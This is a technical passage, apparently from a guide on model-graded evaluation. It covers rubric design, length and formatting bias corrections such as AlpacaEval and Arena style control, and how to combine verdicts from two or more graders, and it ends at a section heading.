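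Interference grew with the number of criteria in the prompt. On ResearchQA, where graders score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B's average change per criterion rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations also changed at least one score for 80% of answers. In one example from a third dataset, Qwen3 14B gave a reply 3 out of 5 for factual support when it graded that criterion alone. When it graded the criterion together with two others, it gave a 2, and its score for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

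Interference makes verdicts inconsistent, but the tests don't show which verdict is right. For two of the four graders, verdicts from the combined prompt agreed with GPT-4.1's slightly more often than separate verdicts did. Further training Qwen3 8B to match its own separate verdicts reduced the inconsistency, raising the share of ResearchQA answers with fully matching scores from 22% to 59%. An evaluator who can't train the grader can use separate calls instead.

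### Checks that ask for too much

Splitting a standard into checks can make it stricter than intended. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write twelve checks for each cloud account and compared them with their own six. A report had to pass every check. All the flawed reports failed under both lists, but 95.8% of the correct reports passed the hand-written list and 4.2% passed the model-written one. Changing the grader made little difference. Nearly all the wrongful failures came from checks for things the task did not require, such as advice to disable anonymous access.

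Even reasonable checks add up. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct replies, and these errors are independent, only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of correct replies pass. Asgari and colleagues saw a similar effect on RAGTruth, a set of replies in which people had marked unsupported statements. A plain request for a verdict passed 81% of the faithful replies and caught 88% of the others. Ten generic checks caught 95% but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. Several of the checks forbade conclusions that combined information from different passages, which the human annotators had accepted.

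The rule for combining checks can matter more than their wording. On a larger set, letting a report fail one model-written check and still pass raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Having a model reword the checks over three rounds left that share at 5.6%.

A grader can be this strict and still have high overall accuracy, because evaluators often test graders on replies with planted flaws. That list of model-written checks catches 98.6% of flawed reports, so on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, it would be right 89% of the time despite failing nearly every correct report.

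To find the checks responsible, Asgari and colleagues split responsibility for each failed reply equally among the checks it failed. If a correct reply fails three checks, each gets a third of the blame. If only one check catches a flawed reply, that check gets all the credit. This split equals the Shapley value, a standard way to share credit in game theory. The evaluator needs only a pass or fail label for each reply, and can then remove checks that get a lot of blame and little credit.

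Asking a model to improve the rubric without labels is much riskier. After Claude models had reviewed the hand-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, because the reviewers added new demands. Of 186 checks the reviewers deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever helped to fail a correct report. Review did no harm only when the model could delete checks but not add or rewrite them.

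### Rubric text that predicts the verdict

A grader can have a precise criterion and still give too little weight to the reply. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. The classifier did better than chance on both HealthBench and a set of research questions.

This alone doesn't prove the grader is at fault. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier could learn, for example, that replies rarely give an exact drug dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests with the same grader, Qwen2.5 7B. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and compared a reply written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the reply fixed and reversed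 the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for replies by one model and 32.2% for replies by another.

The first test is stronger evidence than the second, because in the second a reply can correctly fail both versions of a criterion. If the original is "advises the user to see a doctor" and the reverse is "advises the user not to see a doctor", a reply that never mentions doctors meets neither. Another small model wrote the paired replies and the reversed criteria, so some pairs may be faulty despite a manual check. Larger graders may do better. An evaluator can run the first test on their own grader with a few dozen pairs. If the verdicts rarely change, rewriting the rubric is unlikely to help.

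### Qualities no criterion mentions

Suppose a chatbot warns the user not to mix bleach and vinegar, explains that the mixture gives off a toxic gas, and then adds, "If you've already mixed them, keep scrubbing and it will soon clear." The reply passes all three checks, but its advice to keep scrubbing is dangerous. A grader asked simply whether the reply was safe might have noticed the danger.

Asgari and colleagues tested for such gaps by adding a real weakness to each cloud account after the rubrics were written. One rubric caught every report that left out the new weakness. It ended with an open question, which asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the account. A model had added this question after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. When models later reviewed the rubric without labels, they deleted the question as too vague, and the rubric then caught between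 8% and 25% of these omissions.

A tight rubric therefore benefits from one open question, such as "Does the reply contain any other dangerous advice?" Graders will answer it less consistently than the specific checks. In the security test, the grader could compare the report with a full description of the account. Without such a source, an open question will probably work less well.

### When graders agree on the wrong thing

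A rubric can produce near-perfect agreement among graders and still measure the wrong thing. If the rubric for the bread question were "Does the answer have at least three paragraphs?", every competent grader would prefer the friendly answer that never explains why bread rises.

Real rubrics fail in less obvious ways. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a fixed checklist for biomedical research questions raised the correlation between graders from 0.35 to 0.82, but the study had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts. In *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators assessing models' answers about business decisions also agreed more on checklists than on rubric scores (correlations of 0.52 versus 0.29). But the rubric scores were closer to the evaluators' overall preferences, so the checklist seems to have missed some of what made an answer better.

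Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying a rubric brings graders' scores closer to people's. They split existing rubrics into clauses, found the clauses on which five graders disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human scores. For comparison, Claude also rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

On SummEval, agreement between the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses had little effect, so it mattered which clauses the model rewrote. But the graders' rank correlation with expert scores showed no clear change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, medical conversations and dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

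This may be because the experts never saw the new wording. Where the original clause was ambiguous, the rewriting model had to choose one reading, and all five graders then followed it, even if the experts had read the clause differently. An evaluator with human scores for even a small sample can check for this by comparing them with the scores from the old and new rubrics. In Han and Kim's data, the rubric with randomly chosen edits matched the experts slightly better than the one with targeted edits (0.516 against 0.494), although the difference could be due to chance.

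## Removing the advantage of length and formatting

A clear rubric specifies what should count, but the grader may still reward things that shouldn't. With chatbot answers, these are usually length and markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and bulleted lists. A grader biased in this way might rate three friendly paragraphs about baking above one sentence that explains why bread rises.

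An evaluator who tries to remove the advantage of length and formatting assumes that the features the grader rewards can be named, measured and separated from quality. Words and headings are easy to count but harder to separate from quality, because a thorough answer often needs more words and a recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list. The evaluator can change the grader's instructions, change the answers before the grader sees them, or adjust the totals afterwards.

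### Telling the grader to ignore length

The easiest option is to add a line to the prompt, such as "Do not let length or formatting influence your verdict". There is little direct evidence on whether this works. Soumik recommends it for formatting but didn't test it. The closest comparison is discouraging. Xu and colleagues told graders to ignore the order of score options, and it had almost no effect.

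Prompts that ask for more careful grading have mixed effects. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference for markdown in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no strategy reduced the preference for length in every grader. A prompt with both a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, run with the answers shown in both orders, raised GPT-4o's preference for length from −0.04 to +0.28, where 0 means no preference and 1 means the longer answer always wins. Soumik suggests that longer answers may look more thorough under such a prompt. The test had only 50 pairs, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

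Telling the grader to penalise wordiness relies on the grader being able to distinguish wordiness from length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it can. Three graders (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the verbosity of 2,500 answers from 25 models, and 151 people rated 300 of those answers. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the graders' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44.

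Much of that gap may be noise in the human ratings, whose reliability was only 0.31. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.31}} \approx 0.79$$

The human ratings also tracked the number of disclaimers (0.41) about as well as word count (0.44), while the graders' ratings tracked disclaimers (0.48) much less well than word count (0.87). Noise would lower both human figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't readily explain this difference, although 25 models are too few to be sure the difference is real. Contreras asked for ratings of verbosity, not quality, so the result doesn't show that graders reward length, but it suggests that a grader told to penalise wordiness might penalise long answers instead.

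### Stripping the formatting first

A program can convert every answer to plain text before the grader sees it, removing heading marks, asterisks and bullets. This works for individual verdicts as well as totals, and it doesn't depend on the grader following an instruction. Soumik recommends this conversion for comparing models, because most of the graders tested chose markdown over the same content in plain prose far more often than people did.

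In the small human comparison, two people, one of them Soumik, each judged 30 pairs and agreed with each other on only 53% of them. The graders also favored markdown more strongly on mathematics and factual questions than on creative writing, and Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. Removing the formatting from a table or a block of code can make a correct answer hard to follow, so the evaluator may want to keep it there. The evaluator may also want to count formatting in the grade if the chatbot's users will see it.

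Length is harder to equalise. Cutting an answer removes content, and if another model rewrites all the answers to a common length, the grader is partly assessing that model's writing. Another option is to state a length limit in the question. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is undefined for many requests and that a stated limit removes the ambiguity. The grader can then mark down an overlong answer for breaking an instruction.

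### Adjusting the totals

The statistical approach comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Developers could raise it simply by asking their model for more detail.

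Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the grader's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

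The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside it are:

- **Strength:** $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference between the two models.
- **Length:** $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, sd is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight of length in the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less than the one before.
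- **Instruction:** $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

Setting the length difference to zero removes the second term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose the strength term is −0.4, the weight of length is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the model's probability of winning is logistic(0.36) = 59%. Removing the length term lowers this to logistic(−0.4) = 40%, which makes the baseline the more likely winner. With the length term included, a second standard deviation of length would raise the 59% only to 64%.

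Dubois and colleagues estimate the weight of length separately for each model, by comparing its relatively long answers with its relatively short ones. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change existing scores. But the method requires the difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's to vary. If the model's answers were always longer by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's strength.

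### What the correction achieved

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible, and compared the win rates with those under the standard prompt:

| Model | Uncorrected: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23%, 50%, 64% | 42%, 50%, 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14%, 18%, 25% | 23%, 24%, 23% |
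| Claude 2.1 | 9%, 16%, 24% | 18%, 25%, 30% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and much less well for Claude 2.1, whose win rate still moved by 12 percentage points. Some of the remaining movement may reflect real differences in quality, since asking a model to be brief can make its answer worse.

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, a gain of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour long answers, so closer agreement with them would not show that the corrected grader is free of length bias.

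Developers can still exploit a corrected score, for example by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The model then loses when its answers are short and wins when the lengths match, so the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced an uncorrected win rate of 3.7% and a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before answer length. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

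Two simpler corrections had other weaknesses. Averaging the win rates on longer and shorter answers, with equal weight for each group, was far easier to exploit, and the same trick gained 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference was harder to exploit (3.6 points), but scores changed more when models were asked to be brief or detailed.

Changes in length that aren't meant to exploit the grader can also change the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow length limits scored between 23% and 29%, depending on the limit.

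### Style control on Arena

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adapted the AlpacaEval idea to these votes, and the same method works on a grader's pairwise verdicts. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and takes the probability that A beats B to be logistic($\beta_A - \beta_B$). Style control adds terms for differences in style:

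$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k\right)$$

Each $d_k$ measures the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. For length, it is the difference divided by the combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word pieces) give 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The strengths $\beta$ then rank the models with style held equal.

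The weights $\gamma_k$ are the same for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's length weights. The regression can therefore correct for length even when a model's answers are always long, because it estimates the effect of length from other models' answers too. The drawback is that it assumes length has the same effect whichever model wrote the answer.

When Arena introduced style control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.238 in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. That analysis also added emoji and tone to the regression. Emoji had almost no effect, but voters preferred a cheerful tone, and controlling for it lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's.

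Model graders can weigh length and formatting differently from these voters. Most of Soumik's graders favored markdown more strongly than length. An evaluator should therefore estimate the weights from the grader's own verdicts instead of using Arena's.

The weights can also differ between tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to ranking without style control by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see which positions depend on the correction. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in one type of vote, adding one term for the answer on the left and another for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the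 conversation.

### When length is part of quality

The main objection to these corrections is that a longer answer may be better because of what the extra words contain. A regression on ordinary answers can't separate the effect of length on the grade from the effect of content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and give the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

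Correcting for length can remove much of a model's deserved advantage, even when the grader is fair. Suppose a grader rewards only completeness. A model gives long, complete answers to 80% of the instructions and wins 70% of those comparisons. It gives short, incomplete answers to the other 20% and wins 30% of those, so its overall win rate is 62%. If the long answers exceed the baseline's length by as much as the short ones fall below it, a regression with only strength and length terms treats the whole difference between 70% and 30% as an effect of length, and the corrected win rate is 50%.

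To test whether a correction is justified, the evaluator can change length and content separately. In one set of pairs, the grader compares an answer with a padded copy that adds words but no information. In the other, it compares a complete answer with a truncated copy.

| What the grader responds to | Original or padded copy | Complete answer or truncated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | Tie, or the original | Complete |
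| Length, whatever the content | Padded | Complete |
| Brevity, whatever the content | Original | Truncated |
| Neither | Tie | Tie |

Both sets are necessary because a grader that always picks the longer answer would get every truncation pair right, and one that always picks the shorter answer would appear to do well on the padded pairs. In Soumik's version of the test, all five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but three also tended to prefer the longer answer in the padded pairs. Some correction is reasonable for those three, but for the other two it could remove credit that the longer answers had earned.

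Soumik had a model expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, but some of the expansions came out shorter than the originals. In those pairs, choosing the longer answer doesn't mean choosing the padded one. The truncated copies had lost about 60% of their text, which makes them easy to spot, and the complete answer always came first. A harder test would pair a short, complete answer with a long one that lacks an important point.

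*One Bias After Another* (2026) ran a related test on reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots. Each model compared a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy version of the correct one. A fair scorer would do equally well with both versions. All the reward models showed some effect of length, but several newer ones did worse when the correct answer was wordy. Attempts to remove a preference for long answers can produce this opposite bias, which a fixed penalty on length would make worse. A regression can correct for either bias because its weight on length can be positive or negative.

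If only the ranking matters, a correction may be unnecessary. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade spoken answers, found that when people rated two answers as tied, every grader tested favoured the longer one. The model rankings still held up, with a correlation above 0.9, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and no one model benefited. A model that usually writes longer answers than its rivals would benefit, so comparing average lengths is a sensible first check.

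## Two graders voting

Corrections for length and formatting only work on grader preferences that the evaluator can identify. A second grader can also catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, as long as the two graders make them on different replies. The evaluator keeps the verdict if both graders agree. A split vote has no majority, so the result then depends on the evaluator's rule for disagreements.

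### Rules for disagreements

Suppose two graders each label replies from a chatbot as harmful or harmless. The evaluator can treat a disputed reply in five ways:

| Rule | What happens to a disputed reply | Effect compared with one grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both flag | It is cleared | Fewer false alarms, more misses |
| Flag if either flags | It is flagged | Fewer misses, more false alarms |
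| Average the scores | It counts as half a flag | The total is the average of the two graders' totals |
| Ask a third grader | The third verdict decides | Fewer of both mistakes, if the third grader is usually right about disputed replies |
| Ask a person | The person decides | Fewer of both mistakes, at the cost of the person's time |

The choice between the first two rules depends on which mistake does more harm. If a flag only sends the reply to a moderator, a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss may hurt a user, so "either" makes sense. If a flag automatically suspends someone's account, "both" is safer.

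Accepting a reply only if both graders accept it is the same as flagging it if either grader flags it, so "both" and "either" switch when the graders vote to accept a reply instead of to flag it.

Averaging the two graders' votes postpones the choice between the "either" and "both" rules if the evaluator later needs a yes or no. If a vote to flag counts as 1 and a vote to clear counts as 0, every disputed reply averages 0.5. Flagging replies that average 0.5 or more is then the same as the "either" rule, and flagging only those above 0.5 is the same as the "both" rule.

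### If the graders err independently

Take the earlier example of 1,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and give both graders a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. If their errors are independent, both flag a harmful reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and a harmless one 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The number of flagged replies is

$$\text{both: } 200 \times 0.81 + 800 \times 0.01 = 170$$

$$\text{either: } 200 \times 0.99 + 800 \times 0.19 = 350$$

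The same verdicts therefore give a harmful rate of 17% or 35%, depending on the voting rule. The true rate is 20%, and a single grader would report 26%.

The "both" rule makes 46 mistakes, compared with 100 for one grader and 154 for "either". It makes the fewest here because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones four to one, so avoiding false alarms reduces the total more than avoiding misses does. If 800 of the replies were harmful, "both" would make 154 mistakes and "either" 46.

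Neither rule makes it easier to tell two chatbots apart. Collot and colleagues' formula multiplies the true difference between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This factor is 0.8 for a single grader, for "both" (0.81 + 0.99 − 1) and for "either" (0.99 + 0.81 − 1).

### When the graders share mistakes

Two graders often go wrong on the same replies, for instance because a reply hides its harm well. If each has an error rate of $e$ and their errors have a correlation of $r$, then

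$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that the graders are always wrong about the same replies. With $e = 0.1$ and $r = 0.4$, both graders are wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of replies, nearly five times as many as with independent errors. They disagree on 10.8% and are both right on 84.6%. The totals become

$$\text{both: } 200 \times 0.846 + 800 \times 0.046 = 206$$

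$$\text{either: } 200 \times 0.954 + 800 \times 0.154 = 314$$

The "both" total is now very close to the true 200, but only because the 31 harmful replies the rule misses nearly offset the 37 harmless ones it wrongly flags. That makes 68 mistakes, compared with 46 when the errors were independent, even though the total was further off then. If only 20 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the same graders and rule would flag 62, about three times the true number.

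As the correlation rises towards 1, the "both" and "either" totals approach 260, the result for one grader. The average of the two graders' totals is 260 whatever the correlation, so averaging can't correct a lean that both graders share.

An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a human-labelled sample. Suppose each grader mislabels 30 of 300 replies, and 14 of those are the same replies. Both graders are then wrong on 4.7% of the sample, and

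$$r = \frac{0.047 - 0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.4$$

Fourteen shared mistakes give only a rough estimate. Counting harmful and harmless replies separately is also useful, because two graders may share false alarms but not misses.

### Sending disagreements to a third grader or a person

A third opinion can correct a grade only when the first two graders disagree. The table compares the rules, assuming that a third grader correctly judges 90% of disputed replies and a person all of them.

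| Rule | Independent errors: flagged (misses, false alarms) | Correlation of 0.4: flagged (misses, false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 260 (20, 80) | 260 (20, 80) |
| Both | 170 (38, 8) | 206 (31, 37) |
| Either | 350 (2, 152) | 314 (9, 123) |
| Third grader decides | 217 (6, 22) | 234 (11, 45) |
| Person decides | 206 (2, 8) | 228 (9, 37) |

Two entries in the table have a total of 206, one with 10 mistakes and the other with 68. A total close to the truth is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

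When the two graders' errors are correlated, a human reviewer has fewer disputed replies to check but misses more mistakes. The reviewer checks 180 replies and leaves 10 mistakes if the errors are independent, compared with 108 replies and 46 mistakes if the correlation is 0.4. The remaining mistakes are replies that both graders got wrong, which the reviewer never sees because the graders agreed.

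How much a third grader helps depends on its accuracy on the disputed replies, which are probably harder than average. At a correlation of 0.4, a third grader that judges 90% of them correctly leaves 57 mistakes in all, and one that judges 70% correctly leaves 78. At 50%, 100 mistakes remain, as many as with a single grader.

Some evaluators use the disagreement rate to decide when a person should review the grades. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a Claude model and a GPT model grade every output separately. If they disagree on more than 25% of outputs for any framework in a round, a person reviews every disputed case before the results come out. This check can reveal that the graders read the criteria differently, but a low rate doesn't show that they are right. In the running example, the two graders disagree on 18% of replies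 when their errors are independent and 10.8% when their errors are correlated. Neither rate would trigger a review, and more mistakes go undetected when the errors are correlated. A person could also check a few replies on which the graders agree.

### A tie-breaker for question answering

*CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) uses a third grader only when the first two disagree. The details here come from an earlier version, *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025). Five models each answered 300 questions from each of five question sets, for a total of 7,500 answers. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B marked each answer correct or incorrect, and GPT-3.5 Turbo settled disagreements. All three graders saw reference answers. Three graduate students also marked the answers, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

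Badshah and Sajjad report kappas for four of the answering models on four of the question sets. In all 16 combinations, the tie-breaker procedure agreed with the students better than any single grader did. The table averages the kappas over the four answering models:

| Question set | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two graders and a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
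| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| NQ-Open (real search queries) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The kappas are lower on TriviaQA partly because wrong answers were rare there. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a useful tie-breaker even though it was less accurate than Llama on most of these sets.

The procedure worked well because the first two graders were rarely wrong together. If they have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and disagree on a share $d$ of the answers, both are wrong on

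$$\frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

The published kappas and pass rates imply that Llama was wrong on about 5.3% of the answers in these 16 combinations and Mistral on about 8.0%. They disagreed on 12.2%, so both were wrong on only about half a percent, close to what independent errors would produce.

The reference answers probably account for much of this. A grader that has the right answer only has to decide whether two short texts match. When Badshah and Sajjad removed the references, single graders accepted far too many answers on most of the question sets. On HotpotQA, the students accepted 40% of Mistral 7B's answers. The graders accepted 38% to 39% with references, but without them Llama accepted 64%, Mistral 77% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 83%. Badshah and Sajjad didn't test the tie-breaker procedure without references, so its high kappas shouldn't be expected on tasks with no known answer.

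The third grader broke the tie in 1,318 of the 7,500 cases, or 17.6%. The rate ranged from 4.7% for one model's answers on HotpotQA to 44.3% for another's on FreshQA, a set that includes questions about recent events. FreshQA accounted for 41% of the tie-breaks. Compared with having all three models grade everything, the procedure cut the third grader's calls by 82% but total calls by only 27%, because the first two graders still marked every answer.

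With only two possible verdicts, this procedure is equivalent to a three-way majority vote, because the third vote affects the outcome only when the first two graders disagree, and both methods use it then. Badshah and Sajjad compared the two methods and mostly found this, with nearly identical results in 11 of 16 cases. But for Mixtral's answers on TriviaQA, kappa was 0.76 with the tie-breaker and 0.90 with the full vote. They attribute the difference to cases in which all three models were wrong, but a full vote by the same models would be wrong in those cases too. Some verdicts may have changed between runs, or the data may contain a mistake.

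### Requiring every grader to accept

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested a voting rule on database queries written by language models. A committee accepts a query only if every member calls it correct, so one rejection sends it to a person. This is the "either" rule, used to flag wrong queries.

They chose this rule over a majority for three reasons:

- **Unequal costs:** A wrong query can run without an error message and silently corrupt an analysis, while a wrongly rejected one only costs a person some time.
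- **Shared mistakes:** Graders may make the same mistake, and a majority can amplify a bias that they share.
- **Simplicity:** The rule is easy to apply and to audit.

The first reason is the strongest. The second only partly favours unanimity, because a unanimous committee still accepts a wrong query when all its members make the same mistake. But a majority vote in a committee of three accepts the query when only two members make that mistake. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so their results don't show how much safety unanimity adds.

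Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests about an online shop, 492 queries in all. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases. The same six models then graded the queries in every possible committee of one to six members.

Single graders varied widely, and some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios still accepted nearly all the correct queries and less than about 60% of the wrong ones. That is only a slight improvement, and the error rate is still far too high for a safety check. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, because each added grader is another chance to reject a query, like each added yes/no check in a rubric.

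Ullah and Serwadda measure performance as the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, or sensitivity + specificity − 1. The best single grader scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did only slightly better, so requiring unanimity mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other. Likewise, in the running example, neither two-grader rule improves on the single grader's 0.8.

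Committees that included both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were often among the best of their size, while those with models that were weaker at writing queries were more often near the bottom. Results depended on which model had written the queries, so a team that uses one model to write its queries should test its committee on that model's output. The estimates for wrong queries are less certain than those for correct ones because there were fewer wrong queries to grade. Most of the models wrote correct queries for almost every request.

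### Averaging two graders in HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages scores from two graders made by different developers. Its first version, described by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues in *HELM Safety*, compared 24 models on five safety benchmarks. One benchmark is multiple choice and needs no grader. For the other four, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each score every reply, and the leaderboard uses the mean of their scores. It then averages the five benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means safer.

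Both graders were among the 24 models on the leaderboard, so each helped grade its own replies. Kaiyom and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed.

They chose these two models because both did well on existing benchmarks and other candidates sometimes refused to grade harmful text. The replies that caused the most trouble came from the model DBRX on the HarmBench benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade for only 72.8% of them, compared with 100% for GPT-4o and 99.8% for Llama 3.1 405B, whose few failures were due to badly formatted output.

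A grader's refusals can bias a score because graders refuse most often when the replies are most harmful. If the evaluator drops the ungraded replies, an unsafe model looks safer. If the evaluator uses only the other grader's score for them, that grader alone decides the worst cases. A two-grader set-up therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts as well as for conflicting ones.

It is unclear whether HELM Safety still uses the same two graders. The leaderboard was still being updated in October 2025, when version 1.16.0 was released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists that version's scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes data from version 1.17.0 but mentions only an unnamed "safety classifier". The software's release notes up to version 0.5.7, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of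 helm*, mention no change of graders for HELM Safety, but they don't cover leaderboard updates. New graders could shift every model's score even if the models' replies stayed the same, so anyone comparing scores across versions should check the graders first.

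## Larger panels and the errors their members share

The argument for using a larger panel of graders goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and a large enough group is almost always right. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

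Voting makes a panel's result worse than a single grader's if the graders are usually wrong, and makes no difference if they always err on the same items.

Pat Verga and colleagues applied the idea to model grading in 2024 with the Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL. They replaced one large grader with three smaller ones from different developers, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the panel did better across six datasets. They hoped that models from different developers would make different mistakes.

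### How many votes a panel is worth

The previous section's correlation between two graders' errors extends to a panel of any size. Let each grader's error on an item be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, with variance $v$, and let $\varphi$ be the average correlation between the errors of two graders. The average of $k$ such errors has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\,v + k(k-1)\,\varphi\,v\right] = \frac{v}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right]$$

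With $n$ independent graders the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent graders would carry as much information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same town often give similar answers, so a thousand of them are worth fewer than a thousand independent respondents. A fairly modest correlation is enough to make most of a large panel redundant:

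| Graders | Effective votes, $\varphi$ = 0.1 | Effective votes, $\varphi$ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 2.56 |

The panel can't be worth more than $1/\varphi$ votes, however many graders the evaluator adds. The formula also assumes the graders are about equally accurate. A panel worth 2.18 votes is worth 2.18 typical members, so one unusually good member may still beat it.

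### Nine graders worth two votes

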